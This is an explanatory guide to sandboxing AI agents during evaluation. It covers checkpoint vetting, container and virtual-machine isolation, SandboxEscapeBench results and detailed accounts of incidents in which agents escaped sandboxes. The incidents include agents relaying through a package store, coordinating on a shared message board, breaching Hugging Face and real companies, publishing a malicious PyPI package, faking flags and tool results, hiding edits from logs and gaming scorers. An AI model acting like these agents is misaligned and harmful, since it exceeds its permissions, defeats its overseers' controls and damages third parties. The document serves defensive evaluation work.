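Suppose that an anonymous user has uploaded a modified version of a well-known open model and claims that it gives expert help with hacking. An evaluator wants to test the claim. The repository contains a PyTorch checkpoint, a settings file, a chat template, a Python file for a custom layer and a page of instructions. The evaluator could combine the defences in this order:

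1. Download one exact revision to a machine that holds no passwords, and record the hash of every file without opening any of them in the model's software. Nobody can now swap a file unnoticed. Comparing the hashes with those of the original model's files also shows which files the uploader left alone. The changed ones may have been malicious from the start.

2. Read the instructions, settings, template and Python file as plain text, next to the originals. This should expose a crude attack, such as an instruction to run an unexplained script or a template that contains a command. A careful attacker could still hide something in the Python file, and the checkpoint remains unexamined.

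3. Run more than one scanner on the checkpoint. An alarm stops the intake until somebody has explained it. A clean result makes known malware less likely but says little about a new attack.

4. Copy the checkpoint to a disposable machine with no network connection and load it in the restricted mode of an up-to-date PyTorch, with the option to trust the repository's code switched off. This blocks calls to functions outside the permitted list, unless the loader has an undiscovered flaw. If the loader refuses the file, the evaluator should find out which functions the file needs and why before permitting any of them. Switching to unrestricted loading to save time would undo most of the benefit of this step.

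5. Save the weights as safetensors, move only that file out and delete the machine. Any code in the pickle stays behind.

6. On a clean machine, check that the names and sizes of the arrays match the original architecture. Then load the weights with the original developer's code and settings. This avoids the uploader's metadata, though a flaw in the loading library could still matter.

The custom layer complicates the last step, because the original developer's code doesn't include it. If the layer is short, a programmer can rewrite it from its description. If it is long or obscure, the evaluator has to treat the Python file as an untrusted program and keep it in a sandbox for the whole test. The evaluator can also refuse to test the model, which is reasonable if the only evidence for the claim is the uploader's word.

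Replacing the uploader's files can also change what the evaluator is testing. If the model gives hacking help only because of the altered chat template, a test with the original template will wrongly suggest that the claim was false. To avoid this, the evaluator can read the uploader's template and then use it in a sandbox where commands in the model's answers could do no harm. The sandbox is necessary with either template, because conversion preserves any harmful behaviour trained into the weights.

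## Isolating the machine on which an agent runs

An agent's commands run on a physical computer, the host, which often also runs other people's work. An evaluator can separate the agent from the host with an ordinary container, a hardened container, a virtual machine, or a container inside a virtual machine.

### From containers to nested machines

A container is a group of ordinary programs that the host's kernel keeps apart from the rest. The kernel gives these programs their own view of files, running programs and the network, and limits the memory and processor time they can use. But whenever they open a file or send data, they use the same kernel as everything else on the machine. An agent can get out if the evaluator has mistakenly given the container some control over the host, as in the o1 episode, or if there is a flaw in the kernel or the software that starts containers. Rashidi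 (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, cites a flaw, now fixed, in runc, a program that starts containers and that many agent sandboxes rely on.

To harden a container, the evaluator removes administrative powers that the task doesn't need and blocks rarely used requests to the kernel. A stronger version adds a layer in front of the kernel, such as gVisor, which handles most of the container's requests itself, so few reach the host. An attacker then needs a flaw in gVisor or in the small part of the kernel it still uses. A list of forbidden commands is a poor substitute, because a capable agent can usually get the same effect with another command. Rashidi describes a test of 1,709 such lists from the code-sharing site GitHub, in which 69.0% to 98.6% proved fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

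A virtual machine has its own kernel. The software that runs it, called a hypervisor, presents simulated hardware and uses processor features to keep the machine's memory separate. Even an agent in full control of the virtual machine can reach the host only through a flaw in the hypervisor or the simulated hardware, or through something the evaluator left open, such as a shared folder. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest companies that run models for customers typically use small virtual machines or layers like gVisor, while much open-source agent software relies on standard Docker containers.

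An evaluator can also put the container inside a virtual machine. An agent that escapes the container is then still inside the virtual machine, which should hold nothing of value. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges. This works best if every run gets its own virtual machine, because an agent that escapes its container may reach other containers in the same virtual machine.

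| Arrangement | What separates the agent from the host | What an escape requires | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Restrictions that the shared kernel enforces | A misconfiguration, or a flaw in the kernel or container software | Few |
| Hardened container | Tighter restrictions, sometimes with a layer in front of the kernel | A flaw in the layer or in the part of the kernel still exposed | Slower requests to the kernel; some programs fail |
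| Virtual machine | A separate kernel and a hypervisor | A flaw in the hypervisor or simulated hardware, or an open connection to the host | Memory, starting time and a second operating system to maintain |
| Container in a virtual machine | Both barriers | A way out of the container, then a way out of the virtual machine | The costs of both |

### Speed, money and realism

A container starts quickly because it has no operating system to load. A virtual machine takes longer to start, which matters in a test with thousands of short runs but hardly matters in a hacking run that lasts for hours. A layer such as gVisor mainly slows requests to the kernel, so it slows a program that opens many small files more than one that mostly calculates.

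Developers of new isolation designs report the slowdown each design causes, but the figures are hard to compare. One design in Rashidi's survey, which separates an agent's third-party components from one another, added less than 30% to the running time of most requests. Another can save and restore an agent's state in a few milliseconds. Researchers have almost never tested such designs on a shared benchmark, so an evaluator cannot look up which gives the most protection for a given slowdown.

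Virtual machines also need more memory than containers. If each guest operating system takes half a gigabyte, 200 simultaneous runs need an extra 100 gigabytes. However, the model often costs more than the computer. Many runs in Marchand and colleagues' tests cost around $1 in model use with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the researchers later raised the limit to 100 million. Renting a small virtual machine costs little by comparison. Staff time is probably a larger expense than the rent, since somebody has to build the disk image, keep a second operating system up to date and find out why runs fail.

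Hardening a container can make a test less realistic. Some hacking tools need low-level network access, which a hardened container may block. A programming task may require the agent to start containers, and an evaluator who lets it do so through the host's container software gives it control of the host. Inside a virtual machine, the agent can have full administrative powers and its own container software, because those powers don't extend to the host. A virtual machine can therefore isolate the agent more strongly than a container and also allow a more realistic test, although giving it access to the host's graphics processors remains difficult.

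### How SandboxEscapeBench works

Marchand and colleagues built SandboxEscapeBench, which AISI released in March 2026, to measure how well agents break out of containers. The benchmark uses the nested arrangement to make the test safe. For each attempt, the software starts a virtual machine to serve as the host, places a flag in a file on its disk and starts a deliberately vulnerable container inside it. An agent that escapes the container can read the flag, but it is still inside a virtual machine with no known flaws, which separates it from AISI's real computers.

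The agent gets a command line in the container, with administrator rights in most scenarios. It can connect to the internet but has no search tool. The instructions tell it that it is in a container and must get out, but not what the weakness is. An attempt succeeds only if the agent submits the exact flag. This requirement was useful because some models reported escapes that had not happened. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 86.7% of its failed attempts and submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per attempt.

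The 18 scenarios cover three layers of software:

- **Orchestration** (4 scenarios) is the software that manages containers across many machines. Its weaknesses include excessive permissions and exposed secrets.
- **Runtime** (8 scenarios) is the software that configures and starts each container. These scenarios include both misconfigurations and flaws in the software itself.
- **Kernel** (6 scenarios) covers flaws in how the shared kernel separates programs or limits their powers.

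An expert rated each scenario from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional with experience of container escapes would need to solve it. Levels 1 and 2 take less than half an hour, and AISI estimated one to two hours for the hardest. Two other experts rated the scenarios independently and largely agreed. The researchers also wrote a working solution for every scenario, so no failure could be due to an impossible task.

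### Which containers the models escaped

Each model had five attempts at each scenario. The large models succeeded at high rates on levels 1 and 2. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3, and no model in the first round solved anything at level 4 or 5. Marchand and colleagues report these overall rates:

| Model | Successful attempts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
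| GPT-5 | 50% | 40–60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 39–59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 19–37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 11–27% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% | 9–24% |

Misconfigured containers were the easiest to escape. An evaluator might mistakenly run a container with nearly all the host's administrative powers, let it write to the host's folders, or expose the interface that controls other containers. Even the smaller models often managed the most direct of these escapes. AISI warns that such mistakes are easy to make in developers' tools and improvised test set-ups. Checking the configuration is therefore probably the easiest way for an evaluator to improve an ordinary container. Installing updates promptly addresses known flaws in the kernel and runtime.

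Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so failure on a small budget is weak evidence that a model would fail on a larger one. When the researchers told two models what the weakness was, the hint sped up both when tokens were scarce. With more tokens, it roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard scenarios but made little difference to GPT-5. Keeping the details of a sandbox secret may slow some models down, but it isn't a reliable defense.

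GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5. The researchers suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. It may also have been less willing to try. It refused 4 of the 18 scenarios at first, used language resembling a refusal partway through about 46% of its attempts, and stopped before its tokens ran out in 92.3% of its failures. Opus 4.5 never stopped early. A sandbox might therefore be much less secure against a model that keeps trying than GPT-5.2's score suggests.

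During development, models also found four escape routes that the researchers had not planned. Two relied on default login details left in the virtual machine, and another exploited a kernel flaw other than the intended one. The researchers closed these routes and searched the transcripts of successful attempts for more. They had missed these routes even though they meant each environment to have exactly one, so evaluators should be cautious about believing that their own sandbox has none.

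### Newer models and unknown flaws

The results were out of date within two months of publication. Marchand and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once in five attempts. Anthropic had announced the model less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5. The larger budget may account for part of the improvement, but the older models had solved none of the hardest scenarios.

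Mythos Preview still failed in 14 attempts. If it made five attempts at each of the 18 scenarios, it succeeded in 76 of 90, or about 84%. In all 14 failures the sandbox had stopped responding, usually because the agent had broken it while trying to get out. The sandbox also stopped responding in 20 of Claude Opus 4.6's 31 failures, 19 of GPT-5.4 Pro's 30 and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32. Some crashes disabled only the container, and others disabled the whole virtual machine. The researchers count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent. If an evaluator runs plain containers on a shared machine, a kernel crash could also end everyone else's tests.

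The public benchmark can no longer measure how far models released since April surpass Mythos Preview. AISI keeps a private set of scenarios that may distinguish these models. The public scenarios also involve only known kinds of weakness, so the results don't measure how often a model could escape a fully updated, correctly configured container by finding a new flaw. OpenAI's models did escape an isolated test environment through a zero-day in July 2026, as Anthropic noted when it began its own review.

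The benchmark excludes escapes from virtual machines, attacks on hardware and attempts to persuade staff. It therefore supports the claim that plain containers are inadequate for capable agents, but does not measure how often agents escape from the virtual machines that should replace them. No one monitored the agents during their attempts, so a defended system might stop some of them. But the agents used simple software without web search or long-term memory, and might do better with either.

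### The Claude Mythos Preview escape

Agents in SandboxEscapeBench are told to escape, as was the model in the best-known escape of early 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which the company gave an earlier internal version of the model a secured sandbox computer. A simulated user told it to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher running the test. Many news reports left out this instruction. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) included it, but only after an opening paragraph saying the model had accessed the internet without authorisation.

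The sandbox could contact only a few approved services. The model combined several weaknesses to gain broad internet access, then sent the message. The researcher learned of its success from an unexpected email, which suggests that no alarm had gone off first.

Without being asked, the model also posted details of its method on several public but hard-to-find websites. Anthropic described the model's further actions as more concerning than the escape itself. The posts clearly exceeded the instruction, but it's debatable whether the broad internet access did, since the model had to reach the researcher somehow. The posts could also have helped other people attack similar sandboxes before anyone fixed the weaknesses.

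The sandbox was separate from the computers that ran the model and held its weights. Anthropic saw no sign that the model could reach the weights or any internal system, so it did not regard the episode as a full escape from containment. Still, the agent got out of a sandbox that its developer considered secure, and then did more than its user had asked. Because it had been told to try to escape, the episode doesn't show that it would have tried otherwise.

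Tech Newsday also reports an incident in which the model used a permissions flaw to edit files it was not supposed to change, then took steps to keep the edits out of the logs. An evaluator should therefore store a run's record outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot alter it.

### When nobody tells the agent to escape

Anthropic later tested what its models do without such an instruction. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which a model does routine work in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Something outside the sandbox would help the model finish the work, so it has a reason to leave even though no one has told it to.

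In an account of similar tests, Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports how often three Claude models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

| Model | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), which Anthropic published when it released the model in September, said that Opus 5.5 was much less likely than its recent predecessors to act outside the boundaries it was given. Mythos 5.2 is Anthropic's most capable model for security work, and its low figure suggests that a model can become better at finding weaknesses without becoming more inclined to use them in this way.

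O'Rahilly and Kaviani nevertheless found that recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases. They separately measured misaligned behaviour after the models had done so, which was far rarer than in earlier models. The figures near 3% probably describe something closer to the second measure. An evaluator should care about both, because an agent that only looks around outside the sandbox may still crash a service or read something private.

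Even a rate of 3.1% would mean about 31 cases in 1,000 such scenarios. The scenarios are deliberately tempting, so the rate in ordinary work is presumably lower. But Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic thinks this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The model may show less restraint when it doesn't suspect a test.

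O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried telling the model what the sandbox was and what rules applied, and giving it tools to view and report weaknesses. Simple measures like these cut how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%, which would reduce a rate of one third to about 1.3%. They take little effort but rely on the model's cooperation, so an evaluator testing a version without safety training, or one trained to misbehave, can't expect the same benefit. Anthropic also used the test to tune a product feature that checks an agent's actions before they run.

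Tests like these can miss real weaknesses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that an outside tester saw the new model use a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment. The tester investigated and found that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same flaw. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity but acknowledged that its own tests had not caught it. It has since added measures of sandbox escape to its automated checks, in which Mythos 5.1 tried to reach outside resources about as often as Opus 5 and significantly less often than Mythos 5.

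### What to keep out of the sandbox

An agent can use whatever the evaluator has left on the machine without escaping from it. Passwords and access keys are the most dangerous, since a key to a cloud account works from anywhere with a network connection. The software that runs an agent can also leak keys, even when the model behaves well. Rashidi cites a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that let a malicious code repository obtain a user's keys before the user had decided whether to trust the repository. Anthropic has fixed the flaw.

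If the agent needs a service that requires a key, the evaluator can give the agent a dummy key and route its requests through an intermediary outside the sandbox, which substitutes the real key. The agent can use the service during the run but cannot take the real key elsewhere. It can still do anything the real key permits, so that key should cover only what the task needs and expire when the run ends.

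Weak and default passwords need the same care, even if they protect nothing important. SandboxEscapeBench had default logins that provided a way out its designers had overlooked. Anthropic also found that some of its training environments had accidentally rewarded models for guessing credentials, and that the models had begun to do this in environments outside the training set. The company removed the affected environments from later training.

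The test's answers and the program that scores it should also be kept off the agent's machine. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes used answers that had leaked into its coding environment and did not tell the user. It did this about as often as earlier models, though significantly less often than Opus 5.

Names and internal addresses are harder to remove because they appear in settings that nobody thinks of as secret. In the OpenClaw trial, AISI had blocked outside network access except through its own intermediaries. The agent still identified the institute, an employee and the institute's cloud provider, and learned how part of the institute's internal systems worked. It also built a timeline of the institute's research from the names of more than a thousand models that the institute had fine-tuned. Staff tried to harden the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found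 other ways to recover the same information.

Internal addresses show an agent where to go if it escapes. An agent that uses outside services may also reveal such details in its requests, either through its own reasoning or because a hostile web page contains instructions to do so. An agent that recognises its tester may change its behaviour, for example by deliberately performing badly to seem less capable, which researchers call sandbagging.

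Removing every detail does not solve this last problem, because an unusually empty computer also suggests a test. An evaluator can add invented names and files, after checking that no real person or company uses the names. These details make the sandbox more realistic, but OpenClaw's success is a reason not to rely on them for security. It is safer to assume that the agent will find out who is testing it, and to remove anything it could use to do harm.

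## Closing the network and the services behind it

A sandbox with no internet connection of its own may still reach the internet through another machine. For example, an agent that repairs a program usually has to install software libraries, so evaluators often provide a package store, an internal server that holds copies of software packages. When the agent asks for a library that the store doesn't have, the store uses its own internet connection to download the library from a public site, then keeps a copy and passes it on to the agent.

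A flaw in the store may let an agent choose what the store contacts and so use the store as a relay to the rest of the internet. Security engineers call this flaw server-side request forgery. The store also keeps files, so an agent may be able to leave something there for agents in other sandboxes to read. A firewall around the sandbox can't prevent either, because it has to let traffic through to the store. Any shared service with wider access than the sandboxes poses a similar risk, whether it is a web cache, a log server or a cloud provider's control system.

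Agents at OpenAI used a package store in both ways between May and July 2026 and ended up inside Hugging Face's production systems.

### OpenAI's test environment

Before the incident, each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled the network separately. According to OpenAI's technical report, the rules varied with the work. Some runs had no tools or internet access, while others could install packages or do limited browsing. Containers were not supposed to contact public package sites. Instead, they used Artifactory, a package store made by the software company JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own research network. Some runs could also view web pages through WebCache, a service that fetched internet content under central controls.

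This was a reasonable design for limiting direct connections, but many runs used the same store and logged in with the same credential. Agents in separate containers therefore shared an account on a server that could reach the internet.

The incident centred on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI ran it without cyber classifiers, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model trained to be highly persistent.

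### Notes in the package store

The earliest known file that agents wrote to the store dates from 20 April. The notes began when agents had tasks they could not finish. On 8 May, during training, an agent needed documents from Google Drive to complete a spreadsheet but had no internet access. It tried to make the store fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file behind.

Four days later, another agent lacked a protein database file. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, and left a note in the store asking for it. From 13 May, other agents probing the store found notes like this and added their own. The shared credential already let them write to the store.

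By 26 May, agents had used a request-forgery flaw to reach the internet through the store, relying partly on what they had learned from the notes. On the same day, agents in unrelated research got out through WebCache. They found six Hugging Face access tokens exposed online, used them to create a repository and set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's platform. WebCache was meant to give agents controlled access to web content, but they had used it to write to an outside site. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July attack.

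An internal team noticed some of this activity at the time, but agents kept using the store. On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym took control of it. They used a flaw in how the store renewed login tokens to turn the shared credential, which had ordinary permissions, into administrator access. They created accounts that would outlast their runs and installed add-ons that could run commands on the store's server. Agents then exchanged commands, results and credentials through the store until their activity caused an outage on 4 July.

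OpenAI took the compromised store offline and brought up a rebuilt one early on 6 July. It removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flawed login route and restricted the requests agents could make. The leaders of the response did not yet know how agents had been using the store to communicate. Many runs still shared the single rebuilt store, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

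### The break-in at Hugging Face

Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt store came online. They had found another flaw in it, previously unknown. Later that day they found a new way to leave messages in the store. The internal model had trained during the weeks when the earlier notes and internet route were available, and OpenAI thinks that training reinforced the habit of improvising such channels.

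On 9 July, two agents independently broke out of their containers and gained full control of the virtual machines around them. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent got around them by going through the store.

The agents then gained resources outside OpenAI. They took over a test application that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal was running without requiring a login. Modal confirmed that its platform's isolation had held, so the agents controlled only that customer's container. They also used a credential they had found exposed online to store files in an account on another company's service.

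On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the shared notes, which had become a message board. Early the next morning, an agent exploited a weakness in how Hugging Face's servers handled untrusted datasets to make one server return internal secrets. The secrets were on the board within half an hour. Other agents reproduced the attack, and that afternoon an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server.

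In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one small part of the system to having administrative access across several clusters. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the production workers that process users' datasets, taken full control of at least one underlying machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging, and used some of them to get past the network protection around its code. An agent modified a private code repository, but the change never reached released software.

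Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications. The company had closed the vulnerable routes, rebuilt the affected machines and begun replacing credentials. It did not yet know whose models had attacked it.

OpenAI's own systems remained exposed after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. On 13 July, agents broke into the store again and stole the key it used to approve administrator logins. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found that key and code for using it among files left in the store, and regained administrator access. That day, agents also took over a machine underneath the store through a publicly known kernel flaw and read 956 secrets from the company's secrets service. None of the activity that day contributed to the attack on Hugging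 Face, which was already over.

### Where the accounts differ

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline dated 27 July, reconstructs the attack from the victim's side. A companion page, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, replays 17,613 logged actions from 9 to 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals:

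| Date | Logged actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

Most of these actions failed. The log starts two days before OpenAI's dates for the compromise, apparently because it includes the agents' preparation in an outside sandbox. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes Hugging Face as saying that the intrusion into its own infrastructure lasted roughly two and a half days, which fits OpenAI's account.

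In the same passage, Hugging Face described the attacker as one autonomous agent, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes hundreds of agents, each with its own task. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran the internal model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

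The two reports of 26 August also differ on how many credentials were found by the agent that searched for Hugging Face credentials on 10 July. OpenAI says it found 14, while METR says it quickly found two that worked. One working credential was probably enough to upload a dataset, so the difference hardly matters to the outcome.

The agents' aim at Hugging Face is less clear. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks, and Fortune (2026) had already reported in July that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Soon after setting up the board, they had found a way to generate the correct flag for any task. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they looked for a way past that check.

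METR had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials. Asked to choose one main motive for each agent, the model chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. The investigators did not check these labels carefully, and the categories are hard to separate. An agent seeking records of earlier attempts might have been looking for a solution, or for signs of what the scorer would accept. METR's explanation is still more convincing, because it accounts for why agents that could already generate their flags kept going.

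The accounts also differ on what the agents understood. Fortune suggested that the models did not know they were hacking. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Hugging Face worked from a log of the agents' actions. METR could also read their reasoning, and found that they often recognised the attack as out of scope. Some considered whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent noted that the attack went beyond its task, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

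### What the investigators could not see

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators therefore did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans for repair. The store's replacement on 6 July had erased the earlier messages, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before then.

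The investigators couldn't question the internal model because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data and then work out what was missing. They originally planned to spend only two days at OpenAI. On that first visit they received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They received a much larger set on the third visit, and METR believes its final data cover a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

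METR also could not read most of this material by hand because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. It relied instead on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. METR warns that their summaries may have made the attackers look too well-intentioned or too well-coordinated. It found no case in which the agents it used for the investigation lied, but is not confident that it would have noticed. About 7% of the transcripts also contained tool results that agents had faked.

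OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report. METR says it removed nothing else important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped running at once, including all 11 that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended the runs. If so, the attack slowed partly by luck, and its course is weak evidence of how far the agents could have gone.

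### How one agent's discovery served the others

OpenAI meant each run to be a separate test, but the store connected them. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. According to METR, one agent found the working Hugging Face credentials and the first weakness in Hugging Face's servers. After another agent reproduced the attack and posted its method, hundreds switched to the new target. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

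An agent could thus use access it had not gained itself. In one case, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol took a Hugging Face credential from the board and read ten protected rows of a dataset. Someone who studied only that run would have a poor idea of how the agent got access. The board also makes it harder to judge each model's skill, since an agent may have succeeded by using another agent's work.

Sharing also weakened the token limits on individual runs. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger token budget, which then coordinated many others. Agents with little budget left also volunteered for experiments that could crash their own runs. A failed experiment would have ended the work of an agent working alone, but the other agents on the board learned from it what to avoid.

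Removing the shared credential in July did not separate the runs. Agents could still leave messages using only the permissions needed to install packages, because Artifactory does not keep its users' activity apart. Separate credentials would have made it easier to trace each message to an agent, but they wouldn't have stopped other agents from reading it. Runs are separate only if nothing one agent writes can reach another, whether through a store, a cache or a public website.

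Agents usually found the board while already looking for a way to cheat, often because their task was impossible, so METR's figures don't prove that the board caused them to misbehave. But the agents' reasoning does suggest that they influenced one another. OpenAI lists messages between agents among the causes of the incident, and METR found that agents often joined a shared project without thinking much about whether it would help with their own task. METR's model classified the motives of 100 agents, tagging 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour and 21 as wanting to help their peers.

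The board's influence was occasionally restraining. An agent that had found email credentials in the hijacked Modal container considered writing to a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, but asked the board first. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent appears to have dropped the idea. None of this shows how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face without the board. Finding out would require running otherwise identical agents with and without one.

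### OpenAI's new design

On 20 July, OpenAI began requiring every container in the affected research environment to run inside a small virtual machine. It initially blocked all outbound connections from these runs, and later removed Artifactory from the environment entirely. OpenAI's longer-term design has three main parts:

- **Virtual-machine sandboxes.** High-risk or untrusted code must run in a virtual machine that restricts access to the host.
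- **Two independent network layers.** One set of controls works at the sandbox and another at the surrounding cluster. Separate gateways and firewalls enforce the restrictions, and further controls are meant to prevent a compromised service from changing its own network rules.
- **Removed or hardened services.** OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing every service that high-risk runs can still reach. These runs may not have internet access, even indirectly, except through a cached service for specific kinds of work.

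The table compares these measures with the events of June and July. The judgements are inferences from OpenAI's account, since nobody has rerun the incident under the new design.

| Link in the chain | What would probably have cut it | What would not have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| Agents left messages for other runs | Removing the store, or giving each run its own | Virtual machines, because agents reached the store over the network |
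| Agents gained administrator access to the store in June | Removing the store or fixing the login flaw | A separate credential for each run, if the flaw worked with any ordinary one |
| The store relayed requests to the internet | Cluster-level controls on where the store could connect | Rules at the sandbox, because they allowed traffic to the store |
| Agents used exposed credentials to attack Hugging Face | Cutting off the internet beforehand | Any new control inside the sandbox once agents were online |
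| Agents took over a machine underneath the store on 19 July | An up-to-date kernel, or a virtual machine around the store | A virtual machine around each agent |

The virtual machines would have made the least difference to the attack on Hugging Face. At least two of the agents were already running in virtual machines on 9 July, and they reached the internet without breaking out of them. Stronger sandboxes are still worthwhile, because an agent that cannot get out through the network may attack the host instead.

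The second network layer addresses the central failure. A request-forgery flaw would have been much less useful if the store could have contacted only a few package sites. The protection depends on which sites are allowed. Many research tasks use models or data from Hugging Face, the eventual victim, so a list drawn up for convenience might have included it. Runs can also pass messages to each other through a site that lets users upload files.

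Removing the store would have closed both the outward route and the message board. Hardening it would have been a weaker remedy, because an evaluator who repairs a shared service after each discovery depends on finding the next flaw before the agents do. Agents found new flaws after the July rebuild, and *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reports that the release notes for one Artifactory update listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI.

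For many tests, the evaluator can avoid a shared store by installing the packages beforehand. If the agent has to choose packages during the run, the evaluator can give it a private store with a fixed set of packages and no internet connection, and delete the store afterwards. This uses more disk space, and the agent will sometimes need a package that nobody included. The evaluator can then add the package and start a new run, which is slower than letting the store download it but keeps the network closed.

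OpenAI's design keeps one shared route for some work, the cached internet service, which may fetch live pages for lower-risk runs in approved cases. The events of 26 May are a reason for caution, because agents had used WebCache to create a repository and a relay on an outside site. A cache that can send data or log in to websites gives an agent much of what a direct connection would. A safer version would serve only pages that staff had saved before the run and would keep no record that another agent could read.

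## Checking that the environment is sealed before a run

OpenAI's agents had to find a way around network controls, but models tested by the security company Irregular often needed far less skill because their test environments had internet access that nobody had noticed. Irregular builds simulated company networks in which a client's model tries to find a flag. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026). In 2026, models from all three broke into real organisations from Irregular's environments.

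### Anthropic's four cases

Anthropic disclosed three cases on 30 July 2026 and a fourth in September. The four cases involved seven runs, the earliest in January, and each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Each case had a different fictional scenario, and the model was told in every prompt that it had no internet access.

| Model | Runs | Route to the internet | What it reached | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
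| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | 1 | Through other machines in the exercise | A third party's computer | Took credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Directly from its container | A real company's web application | Copied credentials and several hundred database rows; deleted a user account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | With credentials it found during the task | PyPI, the public library of Python software, and a security company's database | Published a malicious package that 15 real systems ran |
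| Internal research model | 1 | Through the target machines | One company's application | Downloaded files and planted a remote-control script |

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. Irregular had given that company almost the same name as a real one. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the simulated target without finding the user's name. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the company and found the real company's website. It downloaded every user's email address, read chat histories and deleted an account, and stopped only when the site no longer responded. Anthropic's July report described the data theft, and its fuller account in September added the deletion.

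Mythos 5 found a document in the exercise with instructions for the fictional company's developers to install a Python package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, so the model published a malicious one for the company's machines to install. Fifteen outside systems ran it in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in sandboxes to look for malware, which would have limited the damage. But one company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database.

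The environment shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours, partway through a run. The model looked for the target elsewhere, scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

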